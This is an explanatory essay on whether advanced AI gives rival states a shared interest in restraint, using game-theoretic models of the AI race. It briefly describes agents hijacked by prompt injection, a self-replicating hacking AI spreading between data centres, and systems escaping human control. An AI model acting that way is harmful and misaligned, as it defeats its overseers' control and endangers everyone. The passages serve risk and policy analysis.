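# AI as a common threat: does it give rivals a shared interest in coordination?

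## The argument and the games used to state it

The common-threat argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers rival countries and companies alike, and so gives them a shared interest in restraint that they would not otherwise have. In its simplest form, the argument starts from the premise that some dangers from AI cross borders. No government can keep those dangers out alone, because it can regulate only the companies within its reach. So even governments that compete over trade, territory and weapons would each be safer if they coordinated.

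The argument does not depend on goodwill. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026), writing as head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, bases the case on a "shared instinct for self-preservation" and thinks that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring strategic rivals into talks. A common threat here means a danger that would harm all the rivals and that their own conduct can increase or reduce. If they could not affect the danger, they would have nothing to coordinate about.

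### Robert Wright's version

Robert Wright, an American journalist, has been developing the argument since 2023. He had already argued in his book *Nonzero* (1999), according to the critic George Scialabba (2026), that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favours cooperative ways of surviving.

Wright (2023), in the *Washington Post* essay *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War*, asked whether AI should replace "Cold War II" as the organising principle of American foreign policy. Even if readers ignored the scenarios in which AI takes power, he argued, they had reason to worry about waves of unemployment, better tools for malicious hackers and new ways to stoke partisan conflict. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, who hoped that the United States and China would recognise that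 "we're all in the same boat". Hinton cited nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. In the newsletter version of the essay, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) called for a change of course as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but this time toward engagement.

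Unemployment is a weak example of a common threat. If both countries lose jobs to AI, each suffers separately and can pass its own laws in response. Coordination matters only because a country that slows AI down to protect its workers may fall behind one that does not.

A better example is Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) that a Chinese company released in March 2025. In *The real message from China's latest AI sensation*, Wright and Echols (2025) discussed the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that there was no clear way to keep a foreign agent out of American computers. Strangers can take control of such agents by feeding them hidden instructions ("prompt injection"). Even if no American used the agent, damage that began elsewhere on the internet could still reach America. Wright and Echols put agents in the same policy category as pandemics and ozone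 depletion, and concluded in the language of games that nations either cooperate to control the risk (win-win) or face growing chances of disaster (lose-lose).

By July 2026 Wright thought Washington was starting to accept the "non-zero-sum logic" of AI, as he called it in NonZero Newsletter's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. He wrote there that as AI advances, a country will find it harder to stay secure through national policy alone. He argued that America should start by coordinating with China, the other AI superpower. The post appeared shortly after his book *The God Test* (2026), which makes the same case on a much larger scale. In the opening chapter, which Simon & Schuster has put online, he writes that a good outcome will take "a big reorientation of human thought" as well as the right laws and regulations.

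Wright disagrees here with many people who accept his premises. Some American analysts who worry about AI safety but distrust China point out that Washington signed arms control treaties with Moscow while the two were enemies, and could do the same with Beijing. Wright grants that such deals are possible but doubts that a few of them will be enough. In Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), an interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws*, he argues that a nation will feel secure only if it knows that nobody abroad is developing certain kinds of AI, which is much harder to verify than the number of nuclear weapons. He had argued in 2023 that the monitoring would have to be intrusive and the rules open to regular revision, both of which are difficult to arrange during a cold war.

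So he wants to supplement formal inspection with something informal that he calls "organic transparency". When the business people, scientists and performers of two countries mix, each country learns more about what is going on in the other. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of France and England during the Cold War. Americans were confident that neither was plotting against them, partly because so many people travelled and did business back and forth that somebody would have noticed.

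The example supports his argument less than he thinks. France and Britain were allies, and the traffic may have been a result of their friendship as much as a cause of it. It is also unclear how much a visiting scientist would learn about an AI project that a government had decided to hide. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, shares Wright's fears but reaches a much narrower conclusion. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Biden, wants sustained, senior talks on AI risks while each country keeps striving for the lead. He agrees that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, but he sees that as a reason to begin the diplomacy now, whereas Wright sees it as a reason to change the whole relationship.

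Another difficulty is the premise that no country can protect itself alone. In NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* (August 2023), Wright endorsed a warning by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is only as good as "the worst-governed country, company, or technology". Taken literally, this means a Chinese-American agreement would not be enough either, since a third country could undo it. The premise supports a two-country deal only if it is weakened to say that each additional country that adopts safeguards lowers the danger somewhat, and that the two leaders can lower it most.

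### The dangers that rivals might share

Writers offer many dangers under this heading. Three of them fit the definition of a common threat best.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Such a system could harm the country that built it as readily as any other. In the Rozenshtein interview, Wright gives the example of a self-replicating hacking program that moves from data centre to data centre, taking over computing power and growing stronger as it goes. Sullivan, looking further ahead, imagines a powerful system whose aims differ from its makers' and which threatens grievous harm to humanity at large. Chinese officials have voiced similar worries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations,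 who told the Security Council in 2023 that regulation must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

AI could also help a small group carry out an attack that once took the resources of a state. Sullivan lists cyberattacks that paralyse critical infrastructure and new bioweapons that evade detection or treatment. Travellers carry a pathogen across borders whatever its makers intended, and Wright thinks people bent on mass death could produce something much worse than COVID. Each government also depends on the other country's companies to prevent such attacks, because a terrorist can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Strict rules in Washington do little if a developer in Shenzhen is careless, and Beijing has the same problem with American developers.

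Two rivals could end up at war by accident without any third party being involved. Sullivan argues that as both militaries hand more work to AI, they have less time to make decisions, and an automated system may start or escalate a conflict by mistake. Neither side would have chosen the war, and between nuclear powers the losses could far exceed anything either had hoped to gain from faster weapons.

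The overlap has limits even within this list. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, grants that both countries have a stake in preventing AI from acting against its creators' intentions, but adds that many other dangerous uses have military or intelligence value. For example, an AI that finds unknown flaws in software would be useful to spy agencies as well as terrorists. A government may well want to keep that ability for itself and deny it to everyone else.

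The opposing view is that if the first country to build powerful AI can dominate the others, one side's gain is the other's loss and any common interest is irrelevant. Greminger quotes President Trump, who said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an analysis by the consultancy Rhodium Group, describes a competition over whose vision of the world order will prevail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in 2024. People can also favour racing while taking the dangers seriously. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, described to Wright what he takes to be the reasoning at the AI company Anthropic, which is that the leading developer can use its lead to be cautious at the critical moment, so it should build as long a lead as it can. Wright answered that such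 a race gives the country behind a motive to bomb or hack the leader's data centres before it is too late.

### Three games

Game theory can show exactly where these views differ. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is the total value of an outcome to one player, so it already reflects any fear, pride or concern for others that the player has.

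Two countries, A and B, can each race, developing AI as fast as possible at some cost to safety, or pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety work does. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A cell is an equilibrium if A would do no better in the other row and B would do no better in the other column. The outcome may still be very bad for both.

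In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses:

| Zero-sum game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A does better by racing whatever B does (1 instead of 0 if B paces, 0 instead of −1 if B races). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is that both race. If they agreed to pace, each would still get 0. No outcome is better for both of them than any other, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

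A game is non-zero-sum if some outcomes are better, or worse, for both sides together. The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous case. Its name comes from a story about two suspects under separate questioning, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

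Both countries prefer pacing together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B paces and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, which is again the only equilibrium.

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them could run off after a hare. Some authors call it a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game. In the table it takes only a swap of the 3s and the 4s:

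| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to pace if B paces (4 against 3) and to race if B races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, both pacing and both racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*. Pacing then gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. With these numbers, pacing is better when *p* is above one half. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3*p* for pacing and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Reassurance can therefore be enough to get both players to pace in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma that they meet only once, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

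Wright's phrase "non-zero-sum" fits the last two tables equally well, but they call for different remedies. The win-win and lose-lose outcomes that he and Echols describe are the two of the four cells in which both countries do the same thing. Advocates of racing are thinking about the other two, in which the countries act differently. So is Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a hawkish reputation on China, whose change of mind prompted Wright's July 2026 post. Harris wants the American government to take its time over dangerous models, but he fears that China would use the delay to get ahead, especially in cyberweapons. He sees two options, either a treaty that both sides can verify and enforce or a campaign to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. He is open to a treaty almost entirely because he fears China, with the common danger a minor consideration. Rozenshtein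 pressed Wright on the same two cells. He said that even extreme hawks would agree that cooperation with China would be great, but that the question is whether any institutions could make it work from a game-theoretic point of view.

### Interests and behaviour

The common-threat argument usually contains two claims. The first is that AI gives rivals more to gain from coordinating than they had before. The second is that people and states will notice this and act on it. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the first can be true while the second is false, even among players who understand their situation perfectly. Historical cases are less clear-cut. Scialabba thinks Wright has shown that some international governance of AI is a "no-brainer", then adds that nuclear disarmament was a no-brainer sixty years ago and that strict control of greenhouse gases has been one for thirty years.

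Wright makes both claims and is surer of the one about interests. On behaviour, Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026), a review that found his solutions "overly simplistic", quotes him as saying that shared trepidation "can foster cooperation". Labenz read out a bolder line from the book, an idea that he says Wright attributes to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, that the more godlike AI becomes, the more it will frighten us and "the better we'll get at cooperating to tame its ferocity". But Wright also tells Rozenshtein that people are born with tribal biases that make their own nation look right and its adversary wrong, and that these biases are a large part of why the challenge is so steep. His remedy is "cognitive empathy", which means understanding how things look from the other side without necessarily agreeing or sympathising. This suggests that he does not expect fear alone to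 produce cooperation. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), a sympathetic blog review, is more hopeful about fear, saying that external threats "are often effective at dissolving tribal fights", but offers no evidence.

The claim about interests depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how likely each side's conduct makes it, and how much the winner would gain if it never came. Evidence on the claim about behaviour comes from experiments on people who face a shared danger and from the record of states that faced one. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because two governments might sign a treaty only because both had overestimated the danger, or might keep racing even though both would be better off stopping.

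## How a shared catastrophe changes the payoffs

When its rival holds back, a country does better by racing ahead in a prisoner's dilemma, but by holding back too in a stag hunt. A chance that AI development ends in catastrophe makes racing ahead less attractive, so a large enough chance should turn the first game into the second. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen worked out how large that chance must be.

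Papenhausen was answering two writers who think the AI race is unavoidable. Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the people who fear superintelligence are right, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that refrains from building one then has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds one in secret. Ash concluded that the deterrence argument works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

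### The build-or-pause model

Two sides each choose once between building a superintelligence and pausing. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one side builds, its AI escapes control with probability *q*, which is a catastrophe for both. Otherwise the builder uses the AI to take something from the other side, whose loss equals the builder's gain. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI affects the payoffs.

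Let winning be worth 1 and losing −1. Let catastrophe be worth −9, so that it is nine times as bad as winning is good, which is one of the ratios Papenhausen considers. Each payoff is then an average over what might happen:

- A side that builds alone gets (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−9), or 1 − 10*q*.
- A side that pauses while the other builds gets (1 − *q*) × (−1) + *q* × (−9), or −1 − 8*q*.
- If both build, winning and losing cancel out on average, and each gets −9*q*.

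With no danger at all, the table is the same as the zero-sum table given earlier, number for number:

| *q* = 0 | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe makes it a prisoner's dilemma:

| *q* = 0.05 | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| A builds | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

Whatever B does, A still does better by building (0.5 against 0 if B pauses, and −0.45 against −1.4 if B builds), and the same is true for B. But each now gets −0.45 if both build, and would get 0 if both paused. Because of the small danger, they now share an interest in pausing, but neither has a reason to pause alone.

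At 20 per cent the game is a stag hunt:

| *q* = 0.2 | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because building alone brings −1.0 on average and pausing brings 0. If B builds, A still prefers to build, which brings −1.8, compared with −2.6 for pausing. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both build.

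### Where the game switches

The switch comes at the value of *q* where building against a pausing rival is worth exactly as much as pausing. Write *W* for the value of winning and *D* for the value of catastrophe, which is negative. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*, and setting this equal to 0 gives the crossover:

*q*\* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

Here |*D*| is the catastrophe payoff without its minus sign. With the numbers above, *q*\* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is below 10 per cent and in a stag hunt when it is above. The crossover is Ash's 50 per cent for someone who thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

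The formula includes neither the value of losing nor the odds of finishing first, because the crossover compares building alone with pausing together, and a side cannot lose the race in either case. Papenhausen uses this point to argue against Ash that fear of living under a rival's superintelligence, however terrible that would be, cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen is right, but a side does need more confidence in its rival before pausing if losing would be worse.

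Papenhausen also thinks the nuclear comparison is stronger than Ash allows. Acquiring the weapons was a prisoner's dilemma. If building them costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed opponent, each side builds and both end up at −1 in a standoff. Firing them is a stag hunt, provided that each side can retaliate and that striking first somewhat weakens the retaliation. In Papenhausen's illustration, a country that strikes alone gets −2, because the victim hits back, while mutual restraint gives each side 0. If the other side is going to strike anyway, striking too gives −4 and holding fire gives −5. A superintelligence is like the second case, except that the harm comes from the builder's own machine, whether or not an enemy survives to retaliate. The analogy is weaker in that retaliation against a nuclear attack is close to certain, whereas a government may believe that *q* is very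 small.

Companies and countries are plainly hurrying, but this does not show which game they are in, because two sides that expect each other to build will build in either game. Papenhausen credits Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, with making the case earlier. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace accepts that developers are going fast and say they are racing, but she denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even in selfish terms.

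### Common interest and conflict

One can also measure how far a game is from zero-sum. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits any two-player game into two simpler ones. In the first, the common part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs in each cell of the table, so they want exactly the same thing. In the second, the conflict part, the player with the higher payoff in each cell gains half the difference between the payoffs and the other loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. Each player's original payoff is the sum of their payoffs in the two parts.

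Their shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), has an example in which two hot-dog sellers choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 a customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Acting independently, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, they make $600 and $80. The common part of that outcome is $340 and the conflict part is $260. The total rises from $400 to $680, but the second seller will not go to the airport without compensation.

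The same arithmetic applies to the AI race. When A builds alone, the payoffs 1 − 10*q* and −1 − 8*q* average −9*q*, and half their difference is 1 − *q*.

| Outcome | Common part | Conflict part (A's gain, B's loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | −9*q* | 1 − *q* |
| B builds alone | −9*q* | −(1 − *q*) |
| Both build | −9*q* | 0 |

With no danger, the common part is zero in every outcome and only conflict remains. When A builds alone at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the common loss is 0.45 and the conflict part is 0.95. At 20 per cent, they are 1.8 and 0.8. The common loss grows because catastrophe is more likely, and the conflict part shrinks because the winner is less likely to survive to benefit. The two are equal at 10 per cent. This is the same crossover as before, because the lone builder's payoff is the conflict part minus the common loss, which is zero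 at that point.

Building improves A's payoff in the conflict part by 1 − *q*, whether B builds or pauses. In the common part, it lowers A's payoff by 9*q* if B pauses and has no effect if B builds. Common interest therefore grows steadily as the danger rises from zero, but it changes what a self-interested player does only above the crossover, and only if that player expects the other to pause. Even if Wright is right that AI is making relations between America and China more non-zero-sum every year, the two countries may still have no reason to behave differently.

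The split also shows what a deal might look like when one side is ahead. Suppose A would win a race four times out of five, with *q* at 5 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.12 to A and −1.02 to B, so A prefers it to a mutual pause, which is worth 0. Game theorists call this preference deadlock, and Papenhausen notes that at low levels of danger a favourite can be in deadlock even if its rival is not. But racing leaves the two of them 0.9 worse off in total than pausing. Kalai and Kalai propose that the players choose whatever is best for them jointly and then settle the conflict part with a transfer from one to the other. Under their rule both sides pause and B gives A something worth 0.57, which leaves each of them 0.45 better off than racing would.

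Their solution requires binding agreements and payoffs that one player can transfer to the other without loss, like money. States can trade concessions, but they have no currency that can measure the value of their populations' survival, and no court to enforce the bargain. Even the division into common and conflict parts requires measuring both sides' payoffs in the same units, whereas the crossover depends only on comparing A's payoffs with each other.

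### Why the danger must depend on what the players do

A shared danger is not enough to create a shared interest in restraint. Suppose that AI is perfectly safe but an asteroid has a 20 per cent chance of destroying both countries, whatever they do. The payoffs are:

| Unavoidable danger of 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1.8, −1.8 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

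Three of the four cells are the same as in the stag hunt above. The cell in which both pause is now worth −1.8 instead of 0, because pausing does not stop the asteroid. This change removes the common interest. Whatever B does, A does better by building, the two countries' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell, and they have nothing to negotiate about (unless they could deflect the asteroid together). In general, an unavoidable danger with probability *r* multiplies the difference between any two of A's payoffs by 1 − *r*, which makes every choice matter less but never changes which one is better.

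Papenhausen gives an example of a danger that depends on what the rivals do. During the atomic bomb's development, there was a serious fear that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Calculations showed that the chance was small. If it had been large, the rival powers would have been in a stag hunt, since each could remove its own contribution to the danger by not testing.

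AI probably lies somewhere between the asteroid and the bomb, because other developers may carry on while the two leaders pause. Suppose those developers create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even if both leaders pause. If A then builds while the other leader pauses, the total danger has to reach 19 per cent before A would rather have paused. A total of 15 per cent, though well above the old crossover, would not be enough, because A's choice depends on how much danger A adds. This strengthens Bremmer and Suleyman's warning, since a reckless third party increases the danger to everyone and also weakens the leaders' reasons for restraint.

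The threat of a shared catastrophe can fail to deter a player whose rival would cause it anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do). The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the full loss. Because that loss is the same whether a player leads or follows, it cancels out when the player compares the two, and Tan concludes that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear war, where a country that holds its fire avoids the war that its own attack would have started.

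The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the build-or-pause tables. Once B is building, A gains 1 − *q* by building too, however large the catastrophe. But Tan's conclusion holds only for a player who takes the rival's deployment for granted. Tan makes this point when contrasting the paper with the RAND model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where the players can still choose to cooperate.

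Tan calls the cases in which deploying first has a negative payoff, but a better one than coming second, the "suicide region". If the payoff is 0 when nobody deploys, these are in effect the cases that Papenhausen calls a stag hunt. Tan assumes that the players will race in these cases, while Papenhausen sees room for an agreement. Both can be right about the payoffs, because whether the players race or agree depends on what each expects the other to do.

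A danger that both rivals share deters each of them less than one that falls only on the builder. Suppose that a failed AI ruined only the country that built it. At a 20 per cent chance of failure, A would get −1.0 by building against a pausing rival and 0 by pausing. Against a rival that was building, A would get −0.9 by building and −0.8 by pausing. A would do better to pause in both cases, even without a treaty or trust. But sharing the danger gives each side a stake in the other's conduct. If the ruin were private, B would lose less on average from A's project the more dangerous it was, so B would have little reason to help A make it safe. When the ruin is shared, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls a public cost, each side wants the other to be careful.

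### The assumptions and the replies

Some of Papenhausen's assumptions make little difference. If losing hurts less than winning helps, the crossover stays where it was, though both sides prefer the race to a mutual pause when the danger is very low. If losing hurts more than winning helps, the type of game does not change.

The assumption that only the first AI counts matters much more, because it means that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Building is therefore always the better reply to a builder. One reader suggested a "Doomsday" game in which any building destroys everyone. Papenhausen replied that this would be what game theorists call harmony, where pausing is at least as good as building whatever the other side does, but that the model produces harmony only when catastrophe is certain. Papenhausen added that harmony becomes far more common if the loser's AI can also cause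 a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues mention the same gap in their own model, which ends the race at the first success even though a losing state might still build its own system.

The effect is large if the two AIs fail independently and either failure is fatal. With *q* at 20 per cent, the chance of catastrophe when both build is 36 per cent, and each side gets −3.24. A side that pauses while the other builds still gets −2.6, so pausing is now the better reply to a builder as well. With these numbers, harmony begins when *q* passes one ninth. This is just above the crossover of one tenth, so the stag hunt almost disappears. If the loser's failed AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, harmony begins at about 22 per cent. Tan's cancellation fails in these cases too, because building adds to the danger even when the rival has already built.

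Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat later ones or prevent them from appearing. If it could not, a second AI would matter, and the first would also be less valuable to its owner, because a rival would soon have one too. Anyone who doubts the assumption therefore has two reasons to think that building a superintelligence is a mistake.

Rushing could also make the AI less safe, so *q* may be higher when two rivals compete than when one builds alone. The model uses the same *q* for both cases. If the danger is instead 5 per cent with one builder and 20 per cent with two, A does better to build if B pauses (0.5 against 0) and to pause if B builds (−1.4 against −1.8). This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The common danger restrains one side, but each has a motive to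 be the first to commit to building, so that the other backs down.

Another reader questioned the value assigned to winning. For someone who wants the resources of the universe put to good use, the gain from a safe superintelligence might equal or exceed the loss from extinction. The crossover is then one half or higher, in line with Ash's figure. The reader first set this aside, saying that people in power do not reason this way, but then thought of a more ordinary motive, which is that superintelligence might cure ageing. A leader in late middle age who cares mostly about staying alive would lose a few decades in a catastrophe and stands to gain far more by winning. Papenhausen answered that governments, at least, are not thinking about life extension. The reader expected them to start at about the time they take extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence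 seriously.

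## How large the danger must be compared with the prize

The case for racing also starts from the value of winning. Aschenbrenner, who called a safety treaty "fanciful", accepts that superintelligence carries extreme risks. But he argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the first country to build it will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must not let that country be China.

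Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

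He also argues that a lead makes the world safer, because a country two years ahead can use six months of its lead to check that its AI is under control, while a country two months ahead cannot. He is pessimistic about treaties because, by the time both governments are worried enough to sign one, they will also have realised that being months behind could mean being behind for good. On this view, governments come to believe in the danger and the prize at the same time, and they give the prize more weight. Whether they should depends on how large the danger and the prize are.

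### Teams that skimp on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of the trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

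A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth *se* to it, because it matters who owns the AI only if the AI is safe. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

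*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ at 1, it comes to:

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes beating a rival worth more. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and the risk a team adds to its own AI matters only if that team wins. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the danger if each team knows its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to come first. A smaller µ also raises the danger, since teams of nearly equal ability can overtake one another with small cuts to safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups and merging projects.

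In this model a disaster can be no worse than the triumph of the most hated rival, which leaves out the main premise of the common-threat argument. It is easy to put back. If a disaster is worth −*D* instead of 0, the cost of cutting safety is multiplied by 1 + *D*, and so is the level of safety that teams choose:

*s* = µ(1 + *D*)/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams take full precautions without a treaty once *D* reaches 1, the point at which disaster is as much worse than losing as losing is worse than winning. Five teams also do so without a treaty once *D* reaches 4. Each team can adjust its precautions by degrees, and every cut adds to the danger it faces itself, so fear restrains it whatever it expects the others to do. This no longer holds when each team must choose between full precautions and none.

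### RAND's dividing line

Abraham and colleagues give each of two countries such a choice. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or it can accelerate by moving resources away from managing the risks. One of the two is certain to get there first. Their model has four quantities (*A* and *B* here are payoffs, not countries):

- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second, which is positive because the technology spreads.
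- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost to both countries if either of them accelerates. It can be read as the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss.

If both stay at the baseline, each has an even chance of being first and expects (*A* + *B*)/2. A country that accelerates alone is first with probability 1 − *x*, so it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives what it gains by breaking away:

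(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

*A* − *B* is the winner's advantage, and accelerating raises a country's chance of getting it by 0.5 − *x*. If the product of these two quantities is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

Let being first be worth 100 and being second 20, and let *x* be 0.3. One country's payoffs are then:

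| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

The line is at *c* = 16. Accelerating alone brings 66 if *c* is 10, which is better than 60, but only 51 if *c* is 25. A 2 per cent chance of losing 800, ten times the winner's advantage, puts a country exactly on the line. The line also moves with *x*. It would be at 40 if a careful country had no chance against a fast one, and close to zero if acceleration barely helped.

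In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, a second racer adds no danger, so *c* cancels out, as the catastrophe does in the build-or-pause model. A country then gains 16 by accelerating too, so both countries racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. As in the build-or-pause model, the stag hunt becomes a harmony game if a second racer adds enough to the danger. With *c* above 16, that happens once the second racer lowers both countries' payoffs by more than a further 16. A stag hunt is plausible for a runaway superintelligence, where one failure may be enough to ruin everyone, but less so for accidents and misuse, which probably become more common as more developers cut corners.

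#### Returns along the way

A government that decides to race for AGI will not get it at once, and in the meantime AI brings in money and useful tools. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version of their model with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect an interim return that depends on how fast each is going. If *p* is 0.9, a country can expect nine rounds of returns before AGI arrives, so small differences in those returns add up.

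In the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 10, breaking away gains a country 6. If countries stick to the pace they choose at the start, staying at the baseline together becomes stable once it earns each of them about 0.67 more per round than breaking away would. With *c* at 25, breaking away loses 9, but it becomes attractive again if it brings in more than 1 extra per round. The claim that racing together is always an equilibrium can also fail because of interim returns, but only if a careful country earns about 1.8 more per round than a fast one while its rival races ahead.

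It is hard to say whether the returns favour faster or slower development in practice. A company that releases better models sooner usually earns more, but the RAND report mentions that haste might also cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development.

The countries might also respond to each other. Under one strategy in the report, both stay at the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that breaks away then has the advantage for only one round, and with *p* at 0.9 there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in that round. With interim returns set to zero, the report's formula puts that country's expected gain at 1.6 instead of 16. The danger therefore needs to be only a tenth as large to deter it (any *c* above 1.6), provided that each country notices within a round what the other is doing. The report stresses that punishment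 can work only if countries can detect cheating.

### Four worlds

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues ask how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely.

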